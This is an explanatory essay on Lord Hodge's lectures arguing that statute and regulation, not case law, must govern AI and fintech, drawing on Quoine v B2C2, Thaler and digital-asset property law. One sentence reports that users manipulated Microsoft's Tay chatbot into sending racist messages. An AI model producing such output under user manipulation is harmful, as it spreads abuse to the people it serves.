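# Lord Hodge on why legislation and regulation, not judge-made law, must govern AI and fintech

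## What did Lord Hodge argue about judges, AI and financial technology?

Lord Hodge is a Scottish judge who was Deputy President of the UK Supreme Court from 2020 to 2025. In lectures that he began publishing in 2018, he asked whether the law could keep up with artificial intelligence (AI) and financial technology (fintech), the use of AI, large data sets and shared digital records in banking, trading and insurance. He thought it could, but that judges could not adapt it case by case. Legislatures would have to pass statutes, regulators try new methods, and countries agree on common rules. His argument that others should develop this law carries some weight because he sat on the court with the most power to do so.

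Lord Hodge became a Queen's Counsel, or senior advocate, in 1996 and later worked as a judge in Scotland, Jersey and Guernsey. He joined the Supreme Court on 1 October 2013, became Deputy President in January 2020 and chose to retire on 31 December 2025, according to *Deputy President, The Right Hon Lord Hodge, to retire*, published by the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council (JCPC). Supreme Court Justices also sit on the JCPC, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories. Lord Sales succeeded him and was sworn in on 12 January 2026, according to the JCPC's *Swearing in of Lord Sales as Deputy President*.

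### Judges, Parliament and regulators

Common law is law that judges make when they settle a dispute between two parties and give reasons that lower courts must follow in similar cases. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. Regulation consists of the more detailed rules and supervision that come from bodies such as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which take their powers from statute.

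Even legislators can overlook judge-made law. In the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Annual evidence session with the President and Deputy President* (2025), Lord Reed, the Supreme Court's President, recalled a peer who discussed a case with him and thought legislation was the only form of law. Reed now starts tours of the court with the law books, about half of which are past judgments, some from the reign of Elizabeth I.

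Statute overrides judge-made law where the two conflict. Reed gave the committee the example of Burmah Oil, a British company. The RAF bombed its oilfields in Burma during the Second World War to keep them from the enemy. The company sued, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld its right to compensation. Parliament responded with the War Damage Act 1965, which removed that right retrospectively.

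Most judicial law-making is what Hodge calls "interstitial", meaning that judges fill gaps in existing law by small steps from settled principles. He regards this as the proper law-making task of judges, so much of his argument depends on whether new technology needs larger changes to the law.

Scotland's legal system is separate from that of England and Wales. The Supreme Court hears civil appeals from both, but their rules can differ. For instance, Scots property law owes more to Roman law, and Scots lawyers say "delict" for what English lawyers call tort, which is civil liability for harm that doesn't depend on a contract. Reforming English property law therefore would not settle the same question in Scots law, and Hodge usually raised the English and Scottish questions together.

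Lord Hodge's lectures are not law, and a court could ignore them. Judges bind later courts only through their decisions in actual cases, after hearing argument from both sides. The Judiciary of Scotland's *Deputy President of the Supreme Court of the United Kingdom* (2025) appears under a standing notice that published speeches "reflect the individual judicial office holder's personal views" unless otherwise stated. The lectures are valuable as a senior judge's considered opinion about his own institution.

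### "Yes, but it will require legislation"

Hodge made the argument most clearly in *The Potential and Perils of Financial Technology*, a lecture he gave at the University of Edinburgh on 14 March 2019. He asked whether the law could cope and replied, "My answer is yes, but it will require legislation." He said regulation would also have to be innovative, and his favourite example was the regulatory sandbox, in which firms test new products on a small scale under a regulator's supervision. He also called for international agreement on legal and regulatory norms, because fintech transactions cross borders.

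Hodge accepted that judges could deal with some new technology, including smart contracts, which are agreements written in code and carried out automatically when set conditions are met. He compared them to a vending machine that releases a bottle when someone puts money in. British courts judge whether people meant to make a contract by what they outwardly did, so a court should have little trouble holding someone to a program they knowingly agreed to use. If fraud lay behind the deal, a court could not stop the code from running, but it could order the property returned afterwards. Hodge saw a greater problem when computers learn from experience and make contracts with one another that no human devised, which existing contract law does not easily accommodate.

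Jacob Turner, a lawyer who had just published a book on regulating AI, defined it as the ability of an artificial entity to make choices by evaluating. Hodge preferred a broad definition of AI as computer systems that perform tasks which have traditionally required human intelligence, or "tasks whose completion is beyond human intelligence". He had in mind machines that beat champions at chess and Go. Hodge's definition also covers much software that raises no new legal problem. Most of the difficulties he went on to describe come from machine learning, a kind of AI in which a program improves through experience with little or no human intervention.

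Hodge thought the matter was urgent because the technology was changing so quickly. He cited an estimate from the consultancy McKinsey that the changes AI was bringing were happening ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution and at 300 times the scale, "thus having roughly 3000 times the impact". He repeated the figure in later lectures. It is weak evidence, since the last number is the product of the other two and there is no standard measure of a revolution's impact. He had made a more persuasive argument in Shanghai the previous autumn, when he observed that financial innovation tends to outstrip regulation and regulators then have to catch up with what the banks are already doing.

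### Law that helps trade

Hodge wanted legislation and regulation partly to restrain AI and fintech. In Edinburgh he discussed thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges ($927 million by hacking in the first ten months of 2018), the danger that algorithms would deny people credit or insurance on unlawful grounds, and the risk that traders with similar machine-learning strategies would all trade in the same direction and amplify a financial shock.

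Much of the legislation Hodge had in mind would make business easier. He liked to quote Lord Goff, an English judge who wrote that the courts exist to "oil the wheels of commerce, not to put a spanner in the works". In other lectures he also cited Lord Mansfield, the eighteenth-century judge, who said that in commercial dealings it matters more that a rule is certain than which way it goes. This need for certainty explains much of his argument. A bank that lets its computers trade with another bank's computers needs to know beforehand whether the resulting deals bind it, and legislation would settle that. Hodge warned that if either side could walk away from a machine-made transaction, the result might be chaos.

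Hodge also thought some financial technology was worth helping, and he found the distributed ledger most promising. This is a record of transactions held in identical copies by many participants; blockchain, the system behind bitcoin, is the best-known kind. He cited a World Bank estimate that such ledgers could save the financial sector $15–20 billion a year, and he hoped that cheaper services would reach people whom banks turn away. He was less enthusiastic about bitcoin itself, which had fallen from over $19,000 to about $3,800 by the time he wrote the lecture. He expected more from ledgers and digital currencies that established banks would run.

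### How the wording changed

Hodge gave versions of this argument for five years, reusing whole paragraphs. He told the Lords committee in 2025 that he was first asked to lecture on the subject during a visit to China in 2017. The earliest published text is *Financial Technology* (2018), from a lecture in Shanghai on 26 October 2018. He gave *Law and technological change* (2019) to commercial barristers at the Signet Library in Edinburgh, three weeks after the Edinburgh lecture of March 2019. He gave *Technology and the Law* (2020) to government lawyers at Dover House in London on 10 March 2020, and *The Law and AI* (2023) at De Montfort University, Leicester, on 30 November 2023.

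| Lecture | Can judges build the legal regime through case law? | What judges lack |
|---|---|---|
| Hodge, Shanghai, October 2018 | Left open | Not discussed |
| Hodge, Edinburgh, March 2019 | "not practicable" for fintech | "institutional competence" |
| Hodge, Signet Library, April 2019 | "not practicable" for "many of the technological developments" | "constitutional competence" |
| Hodge, Dover House, March 2020 | "probably not practicable" for many of them | "constitutional competence" and "resources" |
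| Hodge, De Montfort, November 2023 | "probably not practicable" for many of them, with generative AI now among the topics | "the resources or the opportunity in hearing individual cases" |

The largest change between Shanghai and Edinburgh was Hodge's claim that case law would not be enough. In Shanghai, in October 2018, he raised the hard questions but mostly left them open. He asked who is legally at fault when a computer's decision causes a loss, how a court connects machines' independent decisions to what the contracting parties intended, and who owns an invention that a computer produces. He wondered whether legislation on liability would be needed, and said that contract law "will have to be developed", without saying by whom. He thought these matters could wait until the practical uses of fintech became clearer. But he was already praising the sandbox and pressing for international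 rules, the other two parts of the thesis he presented in Edinburgh five months later.

The later changes are smaller and easy to overinterpret. "Institutional competence" suggests a question about whether a court settling a dispute between two parties can find out what it would need to know to make such rules. "Constitutional competence" suggests a question about whether judges are entitled to make them. By 2023 Hodge had dropped both phrases and spoke only of practical obstacles. He had also replaced a sentence, present in April 2019 and March 2020, saying that governments and legislatures must bring about the needed legislation. He closed instead with an appeal for collaboration between lawyers, judges, officials and academics. Like the "probably" of 2020, these edits leave more room for judge-made law, since judges who lack time and suitable cases might still do part of the job, while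 judges who lack authority could do none of it.

The parts of the argument he left unchanged count against that reading. From March 2019 onwards, he said in all four lectures that the required changes are not interstitial and that they need policy-making and consultation across disciplines, which a court "cannot perform when resolving individual disputes". This is the core of his argument, and he did not qualify it with "probably". He never explained the edits. He switched from "institutional" to "constitutional" within three weeks, and in the April text the phrase also covers a new sentence about access to justice, which may be all that prompted the change. The edits may also reflect his judicial assistants' help with the research or the different audiences he was addressing. Most likely, he became less categorical about how far case law could go, but there is no good evidence that he changed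 his mind about the need for statute.

### From fintech to AI in general

The last part of the April 2019 lecture deals with the danger of bias when AI is used in criminal justice. Some American courts use software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and judges consult the score when sentencing. Hodge described a study by the news organisation ProPublica, which compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county with what they did over the next two years. Only 20 per cent of those the software marked as likely to commit violent crimes went on to do so. The software also wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate it did white defendants. Defendants could rarely see how the software had calculated their scores from their data.

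Hodge advised that Britain and Ireland should be slow to permit such tools unless prosecution and defence can both see all the data that go into them, either directly or through independent auditors. Developers would also need more diverse and accurate data. He did not say who should impose the disclosure condition. Rules about what each side may see in a criminal trial are fairly close to courts' everyday work, so this passage better illustrates the breadth of his concern about AI than his case against judge-made law.

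In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Hodge also discussed generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, music or computer code on request. He raised new questions about who owns the output, whether developers may train their systems on copyrighted novels and photographs, and how to deal with convincing fakes. He said he was not qualified to judge whether AI threatened humanity. Partway through, he said he should not "focus too much on the problems and the need for regulation", and returned to his earlier concern for commerce by discussing the economic potential of digital assets, which exist in electronic form, such as bitcoin.

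Lord Hodge made many of the same points to the Constitution Committee on 4 June 2025, six months before he retired, in a few minutes at the end of the session. He said that contract and tort law are mostly based on the assumption that human beings do things, and asked how those rules would apply once machines make decisions and contracts. He said patent law might also need review, since the Supreme Court had held in 2023 that the Patents Act does not let the owner of a machine patent what the machine devises. He expected the law to be "in catch-up mode" for a long time. When Baroness Hamwee, a committee member, suggested that he was saying new legislation may be needed, he agreed, and said that several common-law doctrines "may have to be reviewed legislatively".

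## Why does he think courts cannot make these rules case by case?

Hodge argues that AI and fintech need more than gap-filling in the law. He thinks larger changes require policy-making and consultation across disciplines, which a court cannot carry out when settling a single dispute.

The fintech lectures state in a few sentences that courts cannot make these rules case by case, and they barely defend the claim. Hodge (2019) gave the fuller reasoning in *The scope of judicial law-making in the common law tradition*, a lecture at the Max Planck Institute in Hamburg on 28 October 2019. The lecture is about private law in general, but it explains what he means by a gap. He says a judge should decide by existing principles where possible. Where none quite fits, the judge should reason by analogy and prefer the ruling closest to the existing common law. Hodge took this approach from Neil MacCormick,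 who taught him jurisprudence at Edinburgh. Anything more radical needs a democratic mandate, which judges don't have. So a change counts as filling a gap only if an existing principle is close enough to extend.

### Six limits on judges

In Hamburg, Hodge listed six limits on judicial law-making. He did not apply them to AI there, but some are highly relevant to it.

| Limit | What it means | Bearing on AI and fintech |
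|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Lower courts must follow higher ones, and the Supreme Court rarely departs from its own decisions | Slight at first, since few precedents concern machines |
| Retrospective effect | A ruling states what the law has always been, so it reaches past deals | Strong: one ruling could upset trades already made |
| Search for principle | Judges must extend a principle, not invent a result | Strong where the principle turns on what a person intended or knew |
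| Role recognition | Judges lack the resources and the mandate to make policy | Strongest: the fintech argument rests on it |
| Public expenditure | Judges avoid new rules that would cost the state heavily | Slight for trades between banks, greater for AI in public services |
| Parliamentary sovereignty | Judges may not contradict Parliament, which can reverse their rulings | Strong where a statute already covers the subject, as with patents |

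Hodge prefers "role recognition" to the usual term, "judicial restraint", because he thinks the limit on judges' lawmaking is objective, not a matter of judges choosing to hold back. He compares judges with the Law Commissions, the independent bodies that review the law and recommend reforms. A Law Commission can research a whole field, consult interested parties and draft a Bill, which Parliament then accepts or rejects. A court hears the case the parties present, and its ruling binds later courts only on the point it had to decide. Rules for machine-made contracts would affect exchanges, insurers, software firms and small traders, most of whom would not be in the courtroom.

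He also drew on Lord Bingham, a senior judge who in 1997 described five situations in which most judges would hesitate to make new law. One is when a defective rule needs to be replaced with a detailed code, containing exceptions and safeguards, that requires research and consultation. Parts of fintech fit this description well. A court could hold a bank liable for what its software did, but it could not set up a compulsory insurance scheme and fix the minimum cover. Hodge admitted that judges disagree about where the boundary lies, and noted that Bingham spoke only of "most judges".

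Hodge should have said more in his fintech lectures about the retrospective effect of court rulings. In the 1990s the courts began to let people recover money they had paid under a mistake about the law, even if it became a mistake only when a later judgment changed the law. Hodge said in 2019 that the courts were still struggling with the consequences. If a court held that contracts devised by machines had never bound anyone, it would cast doubt on every such contract already performed, whereas a statute can take effect from a chosen date.

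### The asbestos cases

Hodge cites *Fairchild*, a House of Lords decision about mesothelioma, as a warning. The disease typically appears decades after someone inhales asbestos dust, and doctors cannot tell which exposure caused it. A shipyard worker who had several negligent employers could not show that he would have stayed healthy but for a particular employer's negligence, so under the normal rules of causation he would lose against them all. The Lords thought this unjust and created a special rule that let him sue any employer responsible for a significant exposure.

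More litigation followed, and Hodge said the courts "having dug a hole, have had to keep digging". They had to decide whether each employer owed the full damages or only a share, and they chose a share. Parliament reversed that in the Compensation Act 2006. The Supreme Court then had to decide whether the employers' insurers must pay, and later how much an insurer owed if it had covered only some of the years. It split four to three on the last question, with Hodge in the majority. Meanwhile the courts refused to relax the causation rules in the same way for medical negligence.

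The warning is relevant to AI, because a loss caused by software may also have several possible sources, such as the developer, the data supplier and the firm that used the program. But *Fairchild* is weaker evidence that the judges should not have made an exception to the ordinary rule. The exception won sick workers compensation that the rule would have denied them, and Parliament later made it more generous.

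### What contract and tort law can handle

Hodge thinks some new kinds of transaction do not need a statute. Simple smart contracts already fit the objective test of agreement, which is based on outward conduct. The usual remedy for fraud or misrepresentation is rescission, which cancels the contract, but this is little use once the code has carried the contract out. Hodge would rely instead on unjust enrichment, the law that makes people give back benefits they have no right to keep. He accepts that judges would have to develop that law somewhat, which looks like a good example of an interstitial, or gap-filling, change.

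He is much less confident about contracts that learning machines devise between themselves. Suppose two banks' computers settle on terms that nobody at either bank has seen. A judge could hold that each bank accepted in advance whatever its machine agreed to, or could allow one bank to deny that it had agreed to those terms. Hodge thinks the choice would require significant development of contract law.

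Some torts raise a different problem because they involve a state of mind. Fraud depends on what the person making a false statement knew or believed, and conspiracy requires an intention to cause harm. The owner of a trading program may have neither known nor intended what it did. Negligence is more flexible, since it is based on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. But Hodge noticed a difficulty particular to markets, where firms may lawfully cost their competitors money. A court has to know whether a loss caused by a machine was a wrong before it asks who should pay for it, and he said the common law has no ready-made answer.

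### Quoine v B2C2

Hodge's best evidence was a case from Singapore, whose contract law is close to England's. He spent several minutes of his Dover House lecture on the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), issued about two weeks earlier.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98 per cent of the market-making on it, constantly offering to buy and sell to keep trading going. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update its market-making program. The program stopped receiving outside prices and stopped placing orders for trades between bitcoin and ether, another cryptocurrency. Over the next six days the list of available orders shrank.

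B2C2, another trader, used software that set its prices from the orders on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders. On 19 April the shortage of orders triggered this price. The shortage also caused the exchange's system to classify two customers who had borrowed ether as no longer able to cover their loans, so the system automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's.

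The result was 13 trades at or just under 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, about 250 times their market value of roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. At trial, the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) found that Quoine's own terms made a completed order "irreversible".

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. A court may undo a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew about it. Under a more flexible version of the rule, it may be enough that the other side ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody on either side knew that these contracts were being made, so it was unclear whose knowledge should count.

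The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal examined what the programmer, Boonen, knew and intended. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input, so the judges could trace the price back to his decision. They asked whether he had programmed it knowing, or in circumstances where he ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept such a price, and whether he meant to profit from the mistake. They also considered anything he learned before the trades. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority said he would have had to "foresee a perfect storm of events" to have known of this mistake. The contracts stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them.

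Lord Mance, a former Deputy President of the UK Supreme Court who was sitting as an international judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened. He considered the answer obvious, because Boonen himself had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction. The majority thought his approach artificial, because these traders had chosen to let algorithms make their contracts and had not bargained for a chance to review the results.

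Hodge thought the case showed how hard it is to adapt the law to computerised trading "even in the absence of autonomous computers". The flexible rules on mistake belong to equity, a body of law that the Lord Chancellor's court once administered. Hodge doubted that equity could adapt enough to accommodate autonomous trading, and concluded, "Legislation will probably be needed."

He was right about the majority's test. If a program had taught itself to quote 10 bitcoin, there might be no human decision about that price for a court to examine. But Mance's test does not depend on how the software arrived at the price, so a court could already apply it to a learning machine. *Quoine* therefore shows that judges can produce a workable rule for obvious errors in autonomous trading, but also that they disagree over whether to adopt it, partly for policy reasons. Mance's rule prevents windfalls,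 while the majority's lets traders rely on a completed deal. A legislature could choose between them after hearing from the exchanges and their customers.

### What judges have built before

The Hamburg lecture also contains the best material against Hodge's position. Hodge credits judges there with most of the law of contract and tort. Lord Mansfield adapted English law to eighteenth-century commerce, and nineteenth-century judges developed the law on the sale of goods, which Parliament codified only in 1893. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held by three votes to two that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the consumer. The modern law of negligence grew from that decision, which is hard to describe as gap-filling and which the judges made without a consultation.

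Hodge also reported a suggestion that judges are readiest to develop what they call "lawyer's law", and gave the boundaries of negligence as one example. Much of the law on AI could fall under that heading. Whether a firm was careless in relying on a program is the sort of question courts have long answered about other machines.

His best argument is that case law takes too long to develop. Mansfield, he said, was working in a relatively undeveloped area of law. The law of negligence did not develop smoothly after 1932. The Lords adopted a broad general test in 1978, overturned that decision in 1991, and went back to working out the boundaries in small steps. Traders who need to know today whether a machine's contract binds them can't wait that long. Their need for certainty is a stronger argument than the claim that the changes are too big for judges, since small steps have added up to large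 changes before.

Slow steps may also have advantages when nobody knows where a technology is going. In *Certainty and Flexibility in the Law*, Sales (2025) agrees with Hodge that a court conducts no "roving inquiry" and has less information and expertise than government and Parliament. But he also cites the political scientist James Scott, who argued for small, reversible steps in uncertain conditions and saw the common law as an example. Sales was not discussing AI, but the point applies to it too. However, the courts' steps are not very reversible. Hodge could recall only eight cases in the Supreme Court's first ten years in which it departed from earlier decisions.

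### If Parliament does not act first

Hodge accepts that courts cannot refuse to decide a case because the law is undeveloped. He mentions the judges who had to rule on whether doctors could separate conjoined twins when one would die. If a bank sues over a contract made by a machine, the court must either enforce it or decline to, and its decision becomes the law until someone changes it.

In *Fintech and the law*, a response to the Edinburgh lecture, Andrew Dunkley, then head of analytics at the law firm BLM, objected mainly that technology was already moving far faster than regulation. He thought it optimistic to expect Parliament to act before the courts had to deal with questions about AI and fintech, so he argued that judges should develop the capacity to answer them.

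Dunkley quoted Hodge as saying that judges lack the "institutional capacity" for the task, but the word in the published lecture is "competence". The difference matters because judges can acquire capacity by learning about computers, but that learning does not allow them to consult the public, design a licensing scheme or claim a democratic mandate. Hodge welcomed an advisory group that the Lord Chief Justice had set up to help judges learn. So Dunkley is right that courts will have to make some of the rules, but Hodge can agree and still deny that those rulings would amount to a suitable regime. Hodge does not explain how judges should decide cases in the meantime.

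Dunkley also doubted that AI was as new a problem as Hodge supposed. He argued that people always design it, so its acts can be traced back to them in law. AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go but could not cheat, because humans had coded the rules. This argument fits a board game with a fixed list of legal moves better than it fits Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Hodge described. Microsoft withdrew Tay within 24 hours because users had found out how to make it send racist messages, which nobody at Microsoft had designed it to do. In *Quoine*, everyone knew who had written the software, yet the judges still disagreed about the legal consequences.

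### Two cases in Hodge's own court

Hodge sat on two Supreme Court cases in 2023 that tested his view, and in both the court left the wider policy to Parliament.

The UK Supreme Court case *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) concerned a food container and an emergency light that Stephen Thaler said his AI system, DABUS, had invented on its own. Lord Kitchin wrote the judgment, and Hodge and the other three judges agreed. They held that under the Patents Act 1977 an inventor must be a human being. They expressly put aside the policy question of whether the law should protect machines' inventions, and endorsed a lower-court judge's remark that, if it should, the Act "will have to be amended".

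Since the case was about the meaning of a statute, the judges had less freedom than they would in contract or tort. But Thaler did ask them to extend the common-law principle that the owner of a cow owns its calf, arguing that the owner of a machine should likewise own its inventions. The court saw no principled basis for applying a rule about physical property to ideas. It added that the outcome might have been different if Thaler had said he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a tool, which leaves room for the approach Dunkley favoured.

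*Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023), a UK Supreme Court case, arose after fraudsters tricked Fiona Philipp and her husband into having £700,000 sent from her account to the United Arab Emirates. The court rejected her argument that the bank should not have carried out her instructions. According to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2023), it regarded whether banks or customers should bear such losses as a question of social policy for regulators, government and ultimately Parliament. Lord Leggatt's judgment said that courts lack the "institutional competence" for such decisions, according to the barristers' set Maitland Chambers. Hodge had used the same phrase in Edinburgh four years earlier.

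*Philipp* did not involve AI, but it is the closer test of Hodge's argument because the duties a bank owes its customer come largely from judge-made law. It was also fairly easy to defer to Parliament in this case, because the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which provides for a compulsory reimbursement scheme, had received Royal Assent on 29 June, 13 days before the judgment. But the scheme does not cover international payments, so it would not have helped Mrs Philipp.

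## Who made the law of digital assets: judges, Parliament or international bodies?

Digital assets are the fullest test of Hodge's view so far. When he lectured in Edinburgh in March 2019, it was unclear whether English or Scots law allowed anyone to own a bitcoin. Since then High Court judges, law reformers, two legislatures and several international groups have worked on the question. In England judges provided most of the answer, and Parliament confirmed it in one sentence. In Scotland, where no judge had ruled on the question, a statute provided nearly all of it.

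### Why it was hard to own a bitcoin

English law traditionally sorted personal property (roughly, everything except land) into two kinds. A thing in possession is a physical object, such as a gold bar. A thing in action is a right that its owner can enforce only by going to court, such as a debt. In 1885 Lord Justice Fry said that there was no third kind. A bitcoin is neither, because it is not a physical object and nobody has promised to pay its owner anything.

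The classification matters because a property right can be enforced against almost everyone, but a contractual claim only against the other party. The UK government's factsheet on the *Property (Digital Assets Etc.) Bill* (2025) lists the main consequences. If someone steals property, the owner has legal remedies. Property also passes to heirs, is available to creditors when a business fails, and can be security for a loan. If a cryptocurrency exchange collapses, customers who own the coins it was holding can take them back, but customers who only have a claim against the exchange must share what is left with its other creditors.

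In 2014, the Court of Appeal refused to create a third category in *Your Response v Datateam*, and two of its judges made the argument Hodge would make five years later. A data manager had claimed the right to keep a publisher's database until the publisher paid its bill. To agree, the court would have had to accept that someone can possess an electronic thing. Lord Justice Moore-Bick saw "a powerful case" for a third category but thought it was for Parliament to introduce one. Lord Justice Davis worried about lenders who had drawn up their loans on the existing law, and about creditors who might lose out in an insolvency.

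### Vos's answer to Hodge

Sir Geoffrey Vos, then head of the High Court's Chancery Division and now head of civil justice in England and Wales, responded seven weeks after the Edinburgh lecture. In *Cryptoassets as property*, Vos (2019) quoted Hodge's claim that judges lacked the institutional competence to build a regime for fintech, then set out two options. Parliament could write an entirely new code for cryptoassets and smart contracts, or it could remove only the most fundamental legal obstacles and leave the rest to the common law. Vos preferred the second option and called it "both pragmatic and adventurous". It was pragmatic because a full code would need a Law Commission report, a consultation and a long passage through Parliament, and adventurous because people like Hodge doubted that the common law could do this.

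Vos drew on Lord Mansfield, a judge whom Hodge admired. In 1770 Mansfield held that East India Company stock was not money, and described it as "a new species of property". Vos thought that once the law recognised tokens as property and code as capable of making a contract, most of the remaining questions would "answer themselves". He also wanted the private law settled before regulation, because a regulator needs to know what it is regulating.

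The two judges disagreed less than the quotation suggests. Vos accepted that a "quick and simple" statute might be necessary, and he left protection against abuse to regulators. His lecture was about tokens and smart contracts, while Hodge's "suitable legal regime" also had to cover machines that devise their own deals and cause losses nobody intended. Deciding how the law should treat such machines is much harder than deciding whether a bitcoin is property.

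### The 2019 statement and the courts

Vos chaired the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of judges, lawyers and regulators that publishes non-binding statements of how English law applies to new technology. It issued its first, on cryptoassets and smart contracts, in November 2019. Vos (2019) explained in *The Launch of the Legal Statement on the Status of Cryptoassets* that the group drafted a list of legal questions, held public meetings, and asked programmers, financial firms, regulators and lawyers whether these were the right questions. Four barristers then wrote the answers, taking in comments from 29 expert consultees, with the task of stating English law as it was rather than as they would like it to be.

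They concluded that cryptoassets are in general property, even though they are intangible, may exist on a ledger that nobody controls, and are hard to fit into the two old categories of property. But they accepted that nobody can physically possess a token, so nobody can hand one over for safekeeping in the legal sense, as a theatregoer does with a coat. They also accepted that lenders can take only some kinds of security over tokens.

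Mr Justice Bryan adopted this reasoning in the High Court within a month, in *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019). Hackers had locked an insurance company's computers, and the company's own insurer paid a ransom of $950,000 in bitcoin, then traced most of it to an exchange. To have the coins frozen as its own property, the insurer had to show that bitcoin could be property. The judge found the UKJT's analysis compelling and granted the order. Singapore's Court of Appeal cited the UKJT's statement two months later in *Quoine*, though it left open what kind of property a token might be.

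Judges needed to make little new law to get this far. Lord Wilberforce said in 1965 that a property right must be definable, identifiable by third parties, capable of passing to them, and reasonably permanent. In 2012 the High Court applied his test to carbon emission allowances, which, like bitcoin, exist only in electronic form. Extending the test to bitcoin looks like the interstitial law-making that Hodge says judges should do.

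But Bryan, unlike most judges facing a new technology, could use an answer that experts had just written after consulting the industry. The UKJT had done the interdisciplinary work that Hodge said a court cannot do while settling a dispute. It was not a legislature either, and its statement gained legal force only because judges chose to follow it. Neither Hodge nor Vos puts much emphasis on this route, in which a senior judge organises research outside court and other judges then use it.

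The resulting case law was useful but limited. Most of the decisions concerned temporary orders against unidentified fraudsters who did not appear in court to contest them. *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024) was a rare ruling after a trial. The court recognised the cryptocurrency Tether as property, but the victim lost his claim against an exchange because he could not prove that his coins had reached it. These were High Court decisions, so an appeal court could have overruled them.

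### One sentence from Parliament

The Ministry of Justice asked the Law Commission to review the subject, and the Commission reported in June 2023. According to Hodge's summary that November, the Commission found the common law flexible enough to accommodate digital assets but recommended legislation to confirm the point. It also wanted the courts to keep developing the law with guidance from a panel of experts.

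The result was the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which took effect on 2 December 2025, the day it received Royal Assent. It applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Under its single operative sentence, a thing, digital or otherwise, is not barred from being "the object of personal property rights" merely because it fits neither of the two traditional categories.

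The Act deliberately does very little. It removes one objection, which came from Fry's remark, but does not declare that bitcoin is property, define a digital asset or even mention a third category. A court must still decide whether a particular token has the characteristics of property, and could even decide that some tokens are things in action. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* confirms that judges are to draw the boundaries of the new category and work out what rights go with it.

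The government's reason for keeping the statute short is nearly the opposite of Hodge's argument. According to the factsheet on the *Property (Digital Assets Etc.) Bill*, judges can deal with the details "on a case-by-case basis", and firm rules in legislation would respond less well to new technology. The government adds that the courts have always developed personal property law and that the Bill supports that approach. Hodge's summary of the Law Commission's plan had mentioned "a statutory framework", but that phrase overstates what Parliament passed.

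Vos therefore predicted the English outcome better than Hodge did. He was also right about speed. Even this one sentence became law six years after *AA*, and traders who needed an answer in the meantime got it from the UKJT and the High Court. Yet the Law Commission, which found that the common law could deal with digital assets, still thought Parliament should act because no upper court had settled the matter. An upper court can't do so until someone appeals on the right point.

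The English experience fits Hodge's view better on lending. A lender that takes tokens as security needs to know what counts as control of them, what happens if the borrower becomes insolvent, and whether other creditors come first. The Law Commission recommended a dedicated statutory scheme for this, but the government was still considering it when the Act passed. Meanwhile, the UKJT has continued to fill gaps with guidance. In 2024 it concluded, according to the legal news service JD Supra, that existing insolvency law was "entirely capable of convenient and sensible application" to digital assets. *UKJT Report on Control of Digital Assets published* (2026), by the barristers' chambers 3VB, describes a further report, which the group arranged at the Lord Chancellor's invitation, on how people control digital assets in practice. Courts may find such guidance persuasive, but it cannot change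 the order in which creditors get paid.

### Scotland's fuller statute

Hodge helped to make the Scottish law himself, though not as a judge. In March 2020 he told his Dover House audience that he was co-chairing a working group on cryptoassets with the Lord Advocate, Scotland's senior law officer. This appears to be what the Scottish Government now calls its expert reference group, which Hodge chaired and which, like the working group, dates from 2019. According to the Scottish Government's *Digital Assets in Scots Private Law*, the group's members included academics, solicitors, people from the fintech industry and Sarah Green of the Law Commission of England and Wales. The group stopped meeting during the pandemic, resumed in March 2022 with a remit widened to digital assets in general, and reported in November 2023. It recommended a short Act to set out which digital assets can be property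 and how they are transferred.

The Scottish Government's *Digital Assets (Scotland) Bill Policy Memorandum* (2025) explains why ministers did not leave the matter to judges. No Scottish court had considered the status of digital assets. Scotland is a small jurisdiction, so a suitable case might not come for years, and the parties might settle it before judgment. Even then, the court would decide only the questions the parties had raised. There were English decisions, but they do not bind Scottish courts. The memorandum makes Hodge's case against relying on judges and adds the practical point about a shortage of litigation.

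Tokens were also harder to classify in Scots property law, which divides moveable property into corporeal things, such as coins, and incorporeal things, which are mostly rights against other people. A token is incorporeal, but people use it more like a coin. A creditor usually transfers a debt by assigning it and notifying the debtor, but a bitcoin has no debtor. Announcing only that tokens could be property would have left their owners unsure how to sell them. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scotland's barristers, suggested calling tokens "digital corporeals".

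The Scottish Parliament's *Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026* classes digital assets as incorporeal but applies the common-law rules for acquiring corporeal things, with control of the asset replacing physical possession. A person controls an asset if they can start a transfer of it. The Act covers only things that an electronic system makes "rivalrous", so that someone who has spent one cannot spend it again. A digital photograph fails this test because anyone can copy it. The thing must also exist independently of the legal system, which excludes a bank balance because that is only a legal right against the bank.

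| Question | UK Act of 2025 | Scottish Act of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is a digital asset? | No definition | A rivalrous electronic thing that exists independently of the legal system |
| What kind of property is it? | Left to the courts | Incorporeal moveable property |
| Who owns it? | Left to the courts | Whoever controls it, unless someone shows otherwise |
| What if a thief sells it to an honest buyer? | Left to the courts | The buyer becomes the owner |

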